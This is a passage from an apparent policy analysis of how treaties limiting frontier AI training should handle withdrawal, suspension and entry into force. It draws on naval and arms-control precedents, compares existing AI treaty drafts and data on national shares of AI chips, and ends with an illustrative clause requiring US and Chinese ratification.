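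*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from a treaty that caps the computation used to train AI models. If an outsider obtains enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts to build a data centre for them, members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. Finke chose four months because the fastest large data centre so far took around that long to build, so the period would need to be shorter if construction became faster. Four months is already fairly short, in the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

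Finke would include a right to withdraw largely because some capable states might stay outside the treaty. If none did, Finke would leave it out, because states have disputed how others used such rights. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Omitting the clause would therefore make the treaty harder to leave legally, but a government that feels trapped may break it instead.

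### Rules that applied only if everyone took part

Some treaties have applied only while the required states took part, so members did not have to withdraw to be released from their obligations. The 1907 Hague Convention on the laws of land warfare applied only between its parties, and only if every state fighting in the war was a party. Governments did not want their armies to follow rules that an enemy's ally could ignore.

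When the First World War began in 1914, Serbia and Montenegro were both fighting, and neither had ratified the convention. On a strict reading, the convention therefore did not bind Germany and France toward each other, although both had ratified it. An earlier Hague convention of 1899 had wider membership and nearly the same rules, which filled much of the gap. But under the clause, a small state's failure to ratify could release the largest armies in Europe from their duties to one another.

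The clause came up again at the Nuremberg trial after the Second World War, when defendants argued that the 1907 convention did not apply because several of the states at war had never joined it. The tribunal found it unnecessary to decide this, because it held that by 1939 all civilised nations had recognised the rules as customary laws of war, which bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Governments had already abandoned this kind of clause in the 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war, which remained binding between the parties to a war even if another state in the war had not joined.

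New technology treaties can't rely on custom in the same way, because a new cap on a new technology would have no practice behind it, whereas the laws of war had decades of practice by 1939.

### Naval limits and the outsider's battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Any of the five could end the treaty for all of them by giving two years' notice. Japan wanted equality with the two largest navies and gave notice in December 1934, so the limits lapsed for all five countries at the end of 1936.

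Japan also walked out of the talks on a replacement, so the United States, Britain and France signed the London Naval Treaty of March 1936 without it. They kept the 35,000-ton limit on battleships and added two provisions in case a country outside the treaty built larger ones.

One of them concerned battleship guns. The treaty limited their calibre to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any of the Washington signatories failed to accept the lower figure by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, and the limit rose. The Americans had designed their next battleships to allow a switch to 16-inch guns, and they made the switch. Britain had the same right to switch but could not use it, because it had already ordered 14-inch guns so that its new ships would be ready in time.

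The other provision was more general. If a state outside the treaty built a warship beyond the limits, any party could exceed them as far as it thought its security required. That party first had to notify and consult the others, so that together they could keep the increase as small as possible. Early in 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, and Japan refused to tell them. That June they agreed to raise the limit to 45,000 tons.

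Under the procedure, the three members stayed in the treaty and moved to a common limit, but they had underestimated Japan's new battleship. In November 1937 Japan had started building the Yamato, a ship of more than 60,000 tons with guns of about 18 inches. Because Japan had not joined the treaty, the members could not inspect its ships and didn't know the size of the one they were trying to match. Britain suspended its obligations when war began in 1939, as the treaty allowed.

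### Release, suspension or adjustment

In the example of ten rival states, eight was the smallest group that gained from the treaty. A clause that releases every member when membership falls below eight would therefore protect the remaining states from a treaty that harms them. If the treaty instead ended after the first departure, as the Washington treaty did, the nine remaining states would each lose 3.5.

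On the other hand, a strict rule deters departures better. If one exit ends the treaty, a state that leaves gets nothing, while under a floor of eight it can leave and still benefit from the restraint of the other nine. Choosing a starting threshold involves the same trade-off, and the threat has the same weakness, because nine states that still gain from restraint can sign a new treaty. A floor like the Genocide Convention's sixteen parties is simple to apply, but a drafter worried about particular rivals should tie the release to those states, so that the withdrawal of a state like Montenegro can't end everyone's obligations.

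A right to suspend lets each member decide for itself to pause its obligations and come back later. Governments may claim this right even when the text does not mention it. In 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending New START, its treaty with the United States on long-range nuclear weapons, which allowed withdrawal but had no provision for suspension. Russia accused the United States of breaching the treaty. It promised to respect the numerical limits but stopped the inspections and data exchanges that let the United States check, and the treaty has since expired. A written right to suspend could instead free a member from the limit for a fixed period while inspections and reporting continued. That would make it easier for the others to trust a state that wanted to return.

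Proportionate adjustment, as in the London treaty, preserves the most restraint. It works only for numerical limits, such as those on tonnage or computation, and only if members can find out roughly what the outsider has. The drafter also has to decide who judges how large the increase should be. An earlier naval treaty, signed in London in 1930, let a party that felt threatened by an outsider's new ships raise its own limit, and then entitled the other parties to a proportionate increase. This keeps the balance among members, but one government's fears can lead to higher limits for everyone. A maximum for all adjustments would prevent a series of small increases from making the treaty ineffective, and members could then suspend or leave if the outsider went beyond it. Adjustment does not work for a complete ban, such as the ban on nuclear tests, because there is no number to raise, so the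 drafter has to choose between suspension and release.

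## What existing AI treaties and drafts say about entry into force

Governments have signed one treaty devoted to AI, and it does not restrict the development of powerful models. Researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties that would. Several of these drafts do not specify how many states must ratify for the treaty to enter into force, even when they set deadlines that run from that date.

### The Council of Europe's convention

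The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes it as the only treaty among the international instruments on AI. Parties must implement principles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law through their own laws, and can choose how to deal with private companies. The convention does not cap any model's computation or capabilities.

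The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of which must be member states of the Council. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

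All 27 EU countries belong to the Council of Europe, but none of them has signed the convention separately. The EU ratified in its own name and declared that the convention would apply wherever the EU treaties do. The convention will therefore cover 27 of the Council's members, but none of them will count toward the three members needed for entry into force unless they also join separately. Otherwise, the three must come from the other 19 members, of which 15 have signed.

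Those 15 include Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, but also Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino. The convention could enter into force with ratifications from only the EU, Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay, even if the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, which have all signed, did not ratify. This would do little harm in a treaty about rights, because a government that protects its own citizens from misuse of AI loses nothing when another government does not.

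The low threshold has not led to quick entry into force. The EU took twenty months to ratify, although it plans to apply the convention to companies through its existing AI Act. North Macedonia signed in May 2026, and the news site Meta.mk reported that the government still had to analyse the convention and align national law with it. These look like ordinary administrative delays, since no signatory has an obvious reason to hold out. Governments would need to move much faster on a treaty meant to stop something dangerous.

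### A cap that any two states could start

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) is a complete draft treaty, including final clauses. Each party would ban AI models trained with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual unit of training computation, and regulate models above 10²¹. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification. It would take effect for each state that joined later 30 days after that state ratified.

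The draft borrows principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Those treaties needed 43 and 65 ratifications to enter into force, but any two states could bring this one into force. Some of its provisions, such as an emergency hotline, would work with only two members. The parties would also have to hold yearly conferences and negotiate in good faith to create an inspection agency.

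The ban would also start with two members. It covers the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of models above the limit, by both companies and armed forces. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), there were between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025. A state that joined would have to ban software that its businesses and agencies already use. If Iceland had ratified first, the United States would have to impose the ban 60 days after its own ratification, whether or not China had joined. The clause would bind China in the same way, whether or not the United States had joined.

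The two rivals could avoid the problem by ratifying on the same day, much as they joined the Paris Agreement together. A parliament can also add a condition that the treaty lacks. Finke regards START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, as perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement to limit frontier AI. START needed only an exchange of ratifications to enter into force. But when the Russian parliament approved the treaty in November 1992, it barred the government from completing the exchange until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet warheads on their territory, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear states. Ukraine was the last to do so, in December 1994, and START entered into force the same day. Conditions like this protect the state that sets them, but they come after the negotiations, when other governments can no longer bargain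 over the text.

### Two drafts with no rule for starting

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that humanity would die out if anyone used current methods to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose writers say they are not well versed in international law. The draft shares much of its text with a November 2025 agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded.

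Neither draft has an article on when it enters into force, though both set deadlines that run from that date. Both would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require parties to move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) into facilities open to inspection. Parties would have 120 days from entry into force to find, register and consolidate these chips. A review conference would follow three years after entry into force.

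If governments adopted either text as it stands, the Vienna Convention's default rule would apply, and a treaty meant for an emergency could not enter into force until every negotiating state had consented to it. Negotiators would surely add an entry-into-force clause. To write it, they would need to know which states the rest of the treaty depends on, and the two drafts differ on this.

The book's draft creates an agency with an executive council of 15 members. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five seats, and a conference of all the parties, with one vote each, elects the other ten members. A quorum is two-thirds of the council, so the agency could not approve an inspection until at least ten states had joined. But the ten elected members could form that quorum without the United States or China.

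MIRI's agreement depends on the United States and China, the only initial members of its executive council, which decides by consensus. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, in any member country, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their commentary that no agreement would be viable unless both countries were parties, but the articles themselves don't require this. If one of the two later left, the other could make every council decision alone, while the remaining member countries stayed bound.

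Other countries might also hesitate to ratify MIRI's agreement because the council can amend it without the other parties' consent. A third country that ratified would be accepting whatever the United States and China agreed later. Under the book's draft, an amendment takes effect only if every party accepts it or, when the council recommends it, if no party rejects it within 90 days. A government that wants similar protection in MIRI's agreement has to secure it or a council seat before ratifying.

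Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. An entry-into-force clause that required ratification by the producers of most of the world's chips might therefore be impossible to satisfy if it counted Taiwan's output in the total but Taiwan could not ratify. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it follows the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, and an entry-into-force clause would have to allow for it.

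Both drafts also make leaving very hard. A state must give twelve months' notice, and in that time it must hand over its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. This makes it far more important who joins at the start, because a government that ratified and then found its rival outside could leave only by giving up the hardware it needed to compete. Finke's four-month notice period, by contrast, is meant to let members leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider. START limited the risk in another way, by expiring after 15 years unless the parties agreed on a five-year extension, whereas both superintelligence drafts have unlimited duration.

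### What depends on the date

Under both drafts, the date of entry into force determines which models a developer may keep improving. The drafts count any further training of a model created before that date as post-training, which they limit to 10²³ FLOP. People could keep using the older models, because developers have published the trained parameters of many of them and governments could not recall those copies. A developer could therefore use a very large model finished the day before entry into force, but could not lawfully train the same model a day later.

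Exempting models trained before a treaty enters into force gives developers a reason to hurry as ratifications approach the threshold. According to a table by Scher and colleagues, a cluster equal to 100,000 H100s needs less than three hours to perform 10²⁴ operations. It could perform about 500 times as many during a 60-day wait like the one in Miotti and Wasil's treaty. Their draft removes most of what developers would gain by rushing, because it bans the possession and use of every model above the cap, whenever it was trained. But that ban is much harder to enforce against open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can copy. Negotiators could instead exempt only models trained before the day they adopt the text.

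Inspectors need time to prepare. Scher and colleagues want them at every cluster of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, and at those above 1,000 by the tenth day. Governments would have to train staff, track chips and install cameras before the agreement had any legal effect, as the nuclear test ban's Preparatory Commission did with its monitoring stations. A longer wait before entry into force gives inspectors more time to prepare but also gives developers more time.

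The deadlines also conflict. The same timetable has clusters of about 100 H100s registered by day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year. The agreement requires parties to register every cluster above 16 H100s within 120 days, so a country that followed the timetable exactly would breach it.

The book's draft is also vulnerable if its agency is not ready. Each party must report in advance any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP within its jurisdiction, and if the agency has not replied after 30 days, the run counts as approved. The agency can extend the period, but only if it has staff to send the notice. MIRI's agreement requires written approval instead, so no such run could lawfully begin if there were no inspectors.

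### Building up in stages

Scher and colleagues also describe reaching their agreement in stages. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second, the two governments exchange annual confidential reports on their most consequential systems and notify each other of large training runs. In the third, they negotiate the limits and test ways of checking how chips are used, while other countries make their own safety commitments. The formal agreement comes only in the fourth stage.

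The plan sets no number of states, date or test for moving from one stage to the next. Scher and colleagues present it as a hypothetical scenario, so this is a minor criticism. The stages would let each government watch how the other behaves before accepting anything burdensome, which gives some of the reassurance a threshold is meant to provide. But governments could stop at the second stage indefinitely, as the members of GATT did with provisional application. In the fourth stage, they would still have to settle who must ratify.

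Another gradual approach is a framework convention, a broad treaty that leaves detailed rules to later protocols. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that Villalobos and Maas recommend this for AI and suggest that the convention list the planned protocols and a timetable for negotiating them. Each protocol could then have its own threshold. The general treaty might take effect with a few members, as the Council of Europe's AI convention can, while a protocol capping training would take effect only once the most important states had joined. But a state can join the convention and stay out of its protocols, as the United States did when it joined the climate framework convention in 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which contained the binding caps.

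### Conditions about danger instead of membership

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty but no entry-into-force clause, although they think the treaty would need the United States and China to be effective. Developers of models above a set amount of computation would have to undergo audits, and AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in several countries, would judge the results. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make sure that development paused. Their review of earlier proposals compares computation limits, audits, verification and incentives, but has no section on ratification thresholds.

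A condition based on risk makes joining easier, because a party has nothing to stop until an institute finds a danger. It also makes a rival's membership less reassuring, because two countries could both be parties while only one had to pause. An institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, so governments would have to accept one another's results, and they might suspect a rival's institute of being lenient. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. The treaty's entry-into-force clause could require each essential state to have a working institute, much as the Convention on Nuclear Safety required 17 members with reactors.

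| Text | Restriction on training | Condition for entry into force | States it depends on in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | none | five ratifications, three from member states | none in particular |
| Miotti and Wasil | ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | any two ratifications | none in particular |
| Draft from the book's website | ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | none stated | any ten, for a quorum |
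| Scher and colleagues | ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | none stated | United States and China |
| Scholefield and colleagues | pause if institutes find unacceptable risk | none stated | United States and China |

Other proposals in the same review set different compute thresholds. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would reserve models above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban all models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. PauseAI, a campaign group, proposes regulating models above 10²⁵ FLOP and wants the United States and China to join first, then the EU.

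The cap affects how many states an entry-into-force clause should require, because more states could break a lower one. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. At the 2025 price they would cost roughly $31 million, which dozens of governments could afford. The same chips would take about ten months to reach a cap of 2.5 × 10²⁵. More states would also become capable over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years about 37 chips could do what had taken 1,000. Their agreement would ban much of the research behind this trend, but the parties to a treaty that capped only computation would need to revise both the cap and any list of required states.

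### Using trade to gather members

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 using trade to get states to join. As Scholefield and colleagues describe the scheme, an International AI Organisation would certify countries that both enforce agreed safety standards and restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Each new member would make staying outside more expensive, as with the Montreal Protocol's trade bans.

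Scholefield and colleagues think this could be a powerful incentive if the United States and China adopted it. A coalition without them would have much less to withhold, since most leading models come from those two countries. It could still close its own markets, as the EU's AI Act does to systems that break its rules. The EU passed that law without needing any other government to ratify it, but the law cannot stop a developer from training and selling a model outside the EU.

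Some researchers, including Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, doubt that any such treaty is feasible soon. Klein and Patrick point to rivalry between the major powers, the different approaches of the United States, China and the EU, and the slowness of negotiating and ratifying treaties. They expect non-binding agreements and shared norms to come first. These need no entry-into-force clause, but they cannot assure a government that its restraint will depend on its rival's.

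## Writing the clause for an AI restriction treaty

The drafts that would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP don't require any particular state to ratify. To decide which states to require, a drafter has to identify those whose absence would make everyone else's restraint pointless, then test possible clauses against what is known about where the world's AI chips are.

### Whose absence would defeat the treaty

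Only about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips could break the cap in a month of training. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second, the figure that the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website uses. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose each one averages 40% of its top speed. It then performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, and a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 29,000 chip-days. At full speed, 1,000 chips would finish the run in 12 days.

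No participation threshold that governments could realistically meet would rule out a breach. The world's AI chips had a combined capacity equal to 17.1 million H100s, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. A thousand H100s are about one in 17,000 of that total. Even if states with 99% of the capacity joined a treaty, a country that controlled the remaining 1% could in principle reach the cap in about four hours.

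But a breach would not necessarily defeat the treaty. Scher and colleagues set their cap cautiously because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Anyone can already download either model, so an outsider that trained another with a similar number of operations would probably add little danger. Larger runs need far more chips, as the table shows for runs that last 100 days at 40% of top speed.

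| Size of training run (FLOP) | H100s needed | Share of 17.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | about 290 | 0.002% |
| 10²⁵ | about 2,900 | 0.02% |
| 10²⁶ | about 29,000 | 0.2% |
| 10²⁷ | about 290,000 | 1.7% |

Dozens of countries could carry out the smallest training run, but very few the largest. According to the Indian news site ABP Live, India has 1.6% of the world's AI computing power. At that share, all the AI chips in India together would fall just short of finishing a run of 10²⁷ operations in 100 days.

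The number of capable countries will grow as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 290,000 chips to train today would take about 32,000 in two years and 3,600 in four. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation to about a seventh, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. A list of required states that is complete at signature could therefore soon be too short.

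Open-weight models make a single outsider more important. If a developer outside the treaty publishes a model's parameters, anyone, including people in member states, can copy them, and no government can recall the copies. Members could still stop their large data centres from running the model, because those would be inspected. But the drafts let anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, so a model small enough to run on that hardware would escape control. This puts an AI restriction treaty close to the weakest-link case, in which one state can undermine the result for everyone.

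Requiring every state that could do this to join would repeat the test ban's mistake on a larger scale. A drafter can instead separate the states whose absence would defeat the treaty at once from those whose absence would weaken it slowly. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing to stop anyone else, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These rough estimates suggest that members would have time to persuade or obstruct a smaller country. They would have much less time with the United States or China, and much less power over either, so the treaty cannot start without those two.

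### Fifty states, a named list or a share

The newest national figures come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and reports by the research group Epoch AI, which estimates, partly from customs records, where AI chips end up. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's older estimate, for large clusters in May 2025, was about three-quarters for the United States and 15% for China. The table applies the three kinds of clause to both sets of figures.

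| Clause | If the US has 75% and China 15% | If the US has 72% and China 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Any 50 states | can start without either | can start without either |
| US and China by name | needs both | needs both |
| 55% of computing power | the US alone is enough | the US alone is enough |
| 75% of computing power | the US alone is enough | needs the US and a few others, but not China |
| 88% of computing power | needs the US and China | needs the US and either China plus a third of everyone else's computing power, or nearly everyone else |
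| 91% of computing power | needs the US, China and a few others | needs the US, China and half of everyone else's computing power |

Requiring fifty ratifications would be the easiest condition to check but the least useful, because the fifty might not include any country with enough chips for a large training run. Requiring the ratifying countries to hold a set share of the world's AI chips would be little better. Under the veto rule, the United States could block any threshold above 25% on the older figures or 28% on the newer ones, while China could block only a threshold above 85% or 90%. No American government would want a treaty that restrained it and left its main rival free, so it would use its veto until China joined. A threshold of 75% would therefore protect the United States but not China, and would make China's ratification look optional.

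A drafter could make China essential by setting the share at 91%, but naming China would be much simpler. On the newer figures, a 91% share would also require half of the computing power in the rest of the world, so a group of middle-sized countries could block the treaty by staying out together. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's summary of the older data, gives the European Union less than 5%, so the EU could not block the treaty alone.

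The figures are also too uncertain to support a precise threshold. China holds about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips, according to Epoch data reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). If the clause counted chips, China would have a veto at any threshold above 82%. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats the data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because much of China's computing infrastructure is hidden from public view.

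Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. If China had 10% of the world's computing power and a table of national shares missed a third of it, the table would show about 7%. The treaty would then need a threshold above 93%, instead of 90%, to ensure that it couldn't enter into force without China. To correct the table, China would have to admit that it had the smuggled chips.

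Choosing a baseline is also hard. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, if governments fixed the table at adoption, it would cover less than a tenth of the world's capacity two years later. A moving baseline would keep up with the growth but favour the United States. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's estimates, puts the American share of new computing power at 60–63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The United States could also reduce China's weight in the clause by tightening its export rules, which help determine how many advanced chips China can buy.

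Finally, a chip's location is a poor guide to who uses it, because customers can use many large clusters remotely through cloud services, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out. Counting chips by their owner's country would give a different distribution. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and some of their chips are abroad. A government that hosts an American company's data centre would be credited with its chips if the treaty counted by location, but not if it counted by owner.

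Computing power is therefore a poor measure. It tracks the danger fairly well, but governments can't yet verify it, developers can rent it abroad, and it gives the United States a veto at almost any threshold. Naming the two essential states in the clause is better.

### Whether to name the countries that supply chips

Some countries matter to the treaty because of what they sell. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI chips. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two South Korean companies and one American one make most of the special memory the chips use. If these suppliers refused to sell to countries outside the treaty, those without their own chip industry would find it very hard to build new capacity.

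Their absence would hurt the treaty more slowly than the absence of the United States or China. A Dutch machine sold to a country outside the treaty would not produce an AI chip until someone had built a factory around it, which takes years. It is also harder to say which government controls a supplier. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 positions and record which countries hold them. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but operations in Switzerland account for only one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while operations in Vietnam account for four. Neither a company's nationality nor the location of its operations proves by itself that a government has control. A drafter should therefore look for governments that have legal power over both the company and its factories.

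If the clause named every supplier, each would gain a veto over the treaty's entry into force. Suppose the United States and China each have an 80% chance of ratifying and the Netherlands and South Korea each have a 95% chance, all independently. The chance that the first two both ratify is 64%. Also requiring both the Netherlands and South Korea would lower the chance to 58%, while requiring at least one of them would hardly change it. Requiring only one would also deny each supplier the leverage that Russia had over the Kyoto Protocol, because the treaty could take effect with the other.

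Taiwan probably couldn't ratify the treaty, so it would need a separate inspection arrangement that did not treat it as a state, so that China could accept the terms. If the clause made that arrangement a condition of entry into force, a dispute over Taiwan's status could keep the whole treaty from taking effect. It would be safer to put the arrangement in a side agreement and let inspectors begin work in Taiwan as soon as they can.

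### How long governments could afford to wait

An AI treaty would have to start faster than most treaties do. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The table shows how long each treaty took to enter into force after governments adopted or first signed it. The last column shows how much the computing power sold each quarter would grow in that time if the trend held.

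| Treaty | Years to entry into force | Growth in quarterly AI chip sales over that time |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | 0.9 | 2.3 times |
| Montreal Protocol | 1.3 | 3 times |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1.7 | 5 times |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 2.1 | 7 times |
| START | 3.4 | about 20 times |
| Nuclear prohibition treaty | 3.5 | about 25 times |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 4.3 | about 50 times |
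| Kyoto Protocol | 7.2 | too long to project |
| Doha Amendment | 8.1 | too long to project |
| MARPOL | 9.9 | too long to project |
| Convention on the Law of the Sea | 11.9 | too long to project |
| Ballast water convention | 13.6 | too long to project |
| Hong Kong ship recycling convention | 16.1 | too long to project |
| Nuclear compensation convention | 17.6 | too long to project |
| Test-ban treaty | still waiting after 30 | too long to project |

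Eight of the fifteen treaties took more than seven years to enter into force or are still waiting. The fifteen are not a random sample, since several were included because their clauses caused trouble, but even the quicker ones look slow beside the growth in chip sales. AI progress also depends on more than chips. If training methods improved at their past rate during a wait as long as START's, a training run of 10²⁴ operations at entry into force could produce a model that would have needed about 40 times as much computation at signature. The cap would then be much looser in effect than the one negotiators had agreed.

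Even a treaty negotiated by only two governments can be slow to enter into force. START took more than three years. The 2015 deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme took effect about six months after negotiators finished it. It was a political agreement that states did not have to ratify, so it could start quickly, but this also made it easy for the United States to leave in 2018.

### Reducing the cost of waiting

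Drafters can't make parliaments vote faster, but they can make some duties begin earlier and stop a delay from lasting indefinitely.

Reporting is the easiest duty to bring forward because it doesn't require anyone to stop anything. Signatories could apply it provisionally from the day they sign. In Scher and colleagues' staged plan, the American and Chinese reports would cover the purpose and capabilities of each major AI system, the hardware it runs on, and the location and capacity of data centres, but not a model's parameters or algorithms. The drafts call for chip registers 120 days after entry into force. If governments reported earlier, inspectors would have a list of sites to visit when the treaty takes effect. A government might worry about giving this information to a rival that never ratifies, so the two sides should exchange their first reports on the same day.

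A standstill would deal with the rush to train new models before the treaty starts. Signatories would promise not to permit any run above an agreed size while they waited for ratifications. Otherwise they would have only the general duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and governments could argue for years about what that forbids. The standstill limit should be much higher than the treaty's eventual cap, perhaps near the size of the largest run completed so far. Governments might accept such a limit quickly because they would only be agreeing not to exceed what has already been done. It would also be easier to check than a lower limit before inspectors arrive. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days needs about 29,000 chips, and foreign intelligence agencies have a fair chance of noticing the construction and power use of a site that large. A run of 10²⁴ operations over the same time needs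 fewer than 300 chips.

The standstill needs an end date, or governments could rely on it indefinitely and never ratify. One year would be about as long as the Paris Agreement, the fastest treaty in the table, took to enter into force. If the AI treaty had not entered into force by then, the standstill would lapse unless both the United States and China chose to extend it. States that had ratified could also decide individually to apply the treaty among themselves, without binding any state that had joined on condition that a rival did too.

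Once the treaty is in force, members need a way to respond if one of the two essential states leaves or cheats. They could have the right to suspend the training cap for a fixed period while inspections continue. A breach by just any country should not trigger this right. About 300 chips can break a cap of 10²⁴ in a little over three months, so a rule that released everyone after any outsider's breach could end the cap almost as soon as it began.

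The following clause combines these parts. It is an illustration, not a text that any government or organisation has proposed.

> 1. This Treaty enters into force 30 days after China, the United States and eight other States, including at least one of the Netherlands and South Korea, have ratified it.
> 2. From signature, each signatory shall declare its AI chip clusters and planned training runs.
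> 3. Once China and the United States have signed, no signatory shall permit training above the level in Annex A. Paragraphs 2 and 3 lapse 12 months after both have signed, unless both extend them.
> 4. If the Treaty is not in force when paragraphs 2 and 3 lapse, the States that have ratified it may apply it among themselves.
> 5. If China or the United States withdraws or exceeds the training limit, any Party may suspend that limit, but not inspections, for 90 days.

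The eight additional states would give the treaty members besides the two rivals, share the cost of inspections and, with the rivals, make up the ten-member quorum that the book's draft requires for its council. Requiring more than eight would add delay without making the cap more effective at the start. Annex A would set one limit for everyone, so no government could gain room by exaggerating the size of its past training runs. The 30-day wait is short because inspectors would already have the declarations. But the training cap could still begin before the inspectors were ready, so governments would have to fund and staff the inspectorate during the year of standstill.

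Suspension is the provision most open to abuse. Each party would judge for itself whether China or the United States had exceeded the limit, and a government that wanted to stop complying could claim a breach on weak evidence. Requiring the council to approve each suspension would be worse if its only members were the United States and China, since the accused state could block it. The 90-day period limits the damage from a false claim, and a fuller text would require the suspending party to publish its evidence.

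Paragraph 4 would achieve little if China or the United States refused to ratify. The other parties could still share information, control their exports and build the inspectorate, but most of them train few large models, so their restraint alone would not reduce the main danger. The clause carries this risk because a cap that bound only one of the two rivals would probably not last.

### Could members manage the states that stay out?

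Requiring only two named states and one of two suppliers to join makes sense only if the members can constrain non-members. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which also wrote the Scher et al. agreement, argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could do this without worldwide membership. It expects the coalition to need the United States and China, along with supply countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands.

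The argument depends on how hard AI chips are to make. Outsiders could not buy new chips from the coalition, and the ones they already had would gradually wear out or fall behind. Members would monitor their own data centres so that outsiders could not rent them for forbidden training. They would also bar their companies and citizens from helping with banned research abroad, so a laboratory could not avoid the ban by moving to a country outside the treaty.

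Under MIRI's plan, countries that joined could also use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer members would get technical and financial help. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on their AI hardware. Members would agree not to treat such strikes as aggression, but the country attacked would have made no such promise. The threat is much more credible against a small country than against one with nuclear weapons.

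MIRI accepts that failing to control a single outsider could undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint, which makes its comparison with nuclear weapons less reassuring. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear-armed states low, but India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea still built weapons. If one uncontrolled superintelligence would be as dangerous as MIRI believes, the same record in AI would be a complete failure.

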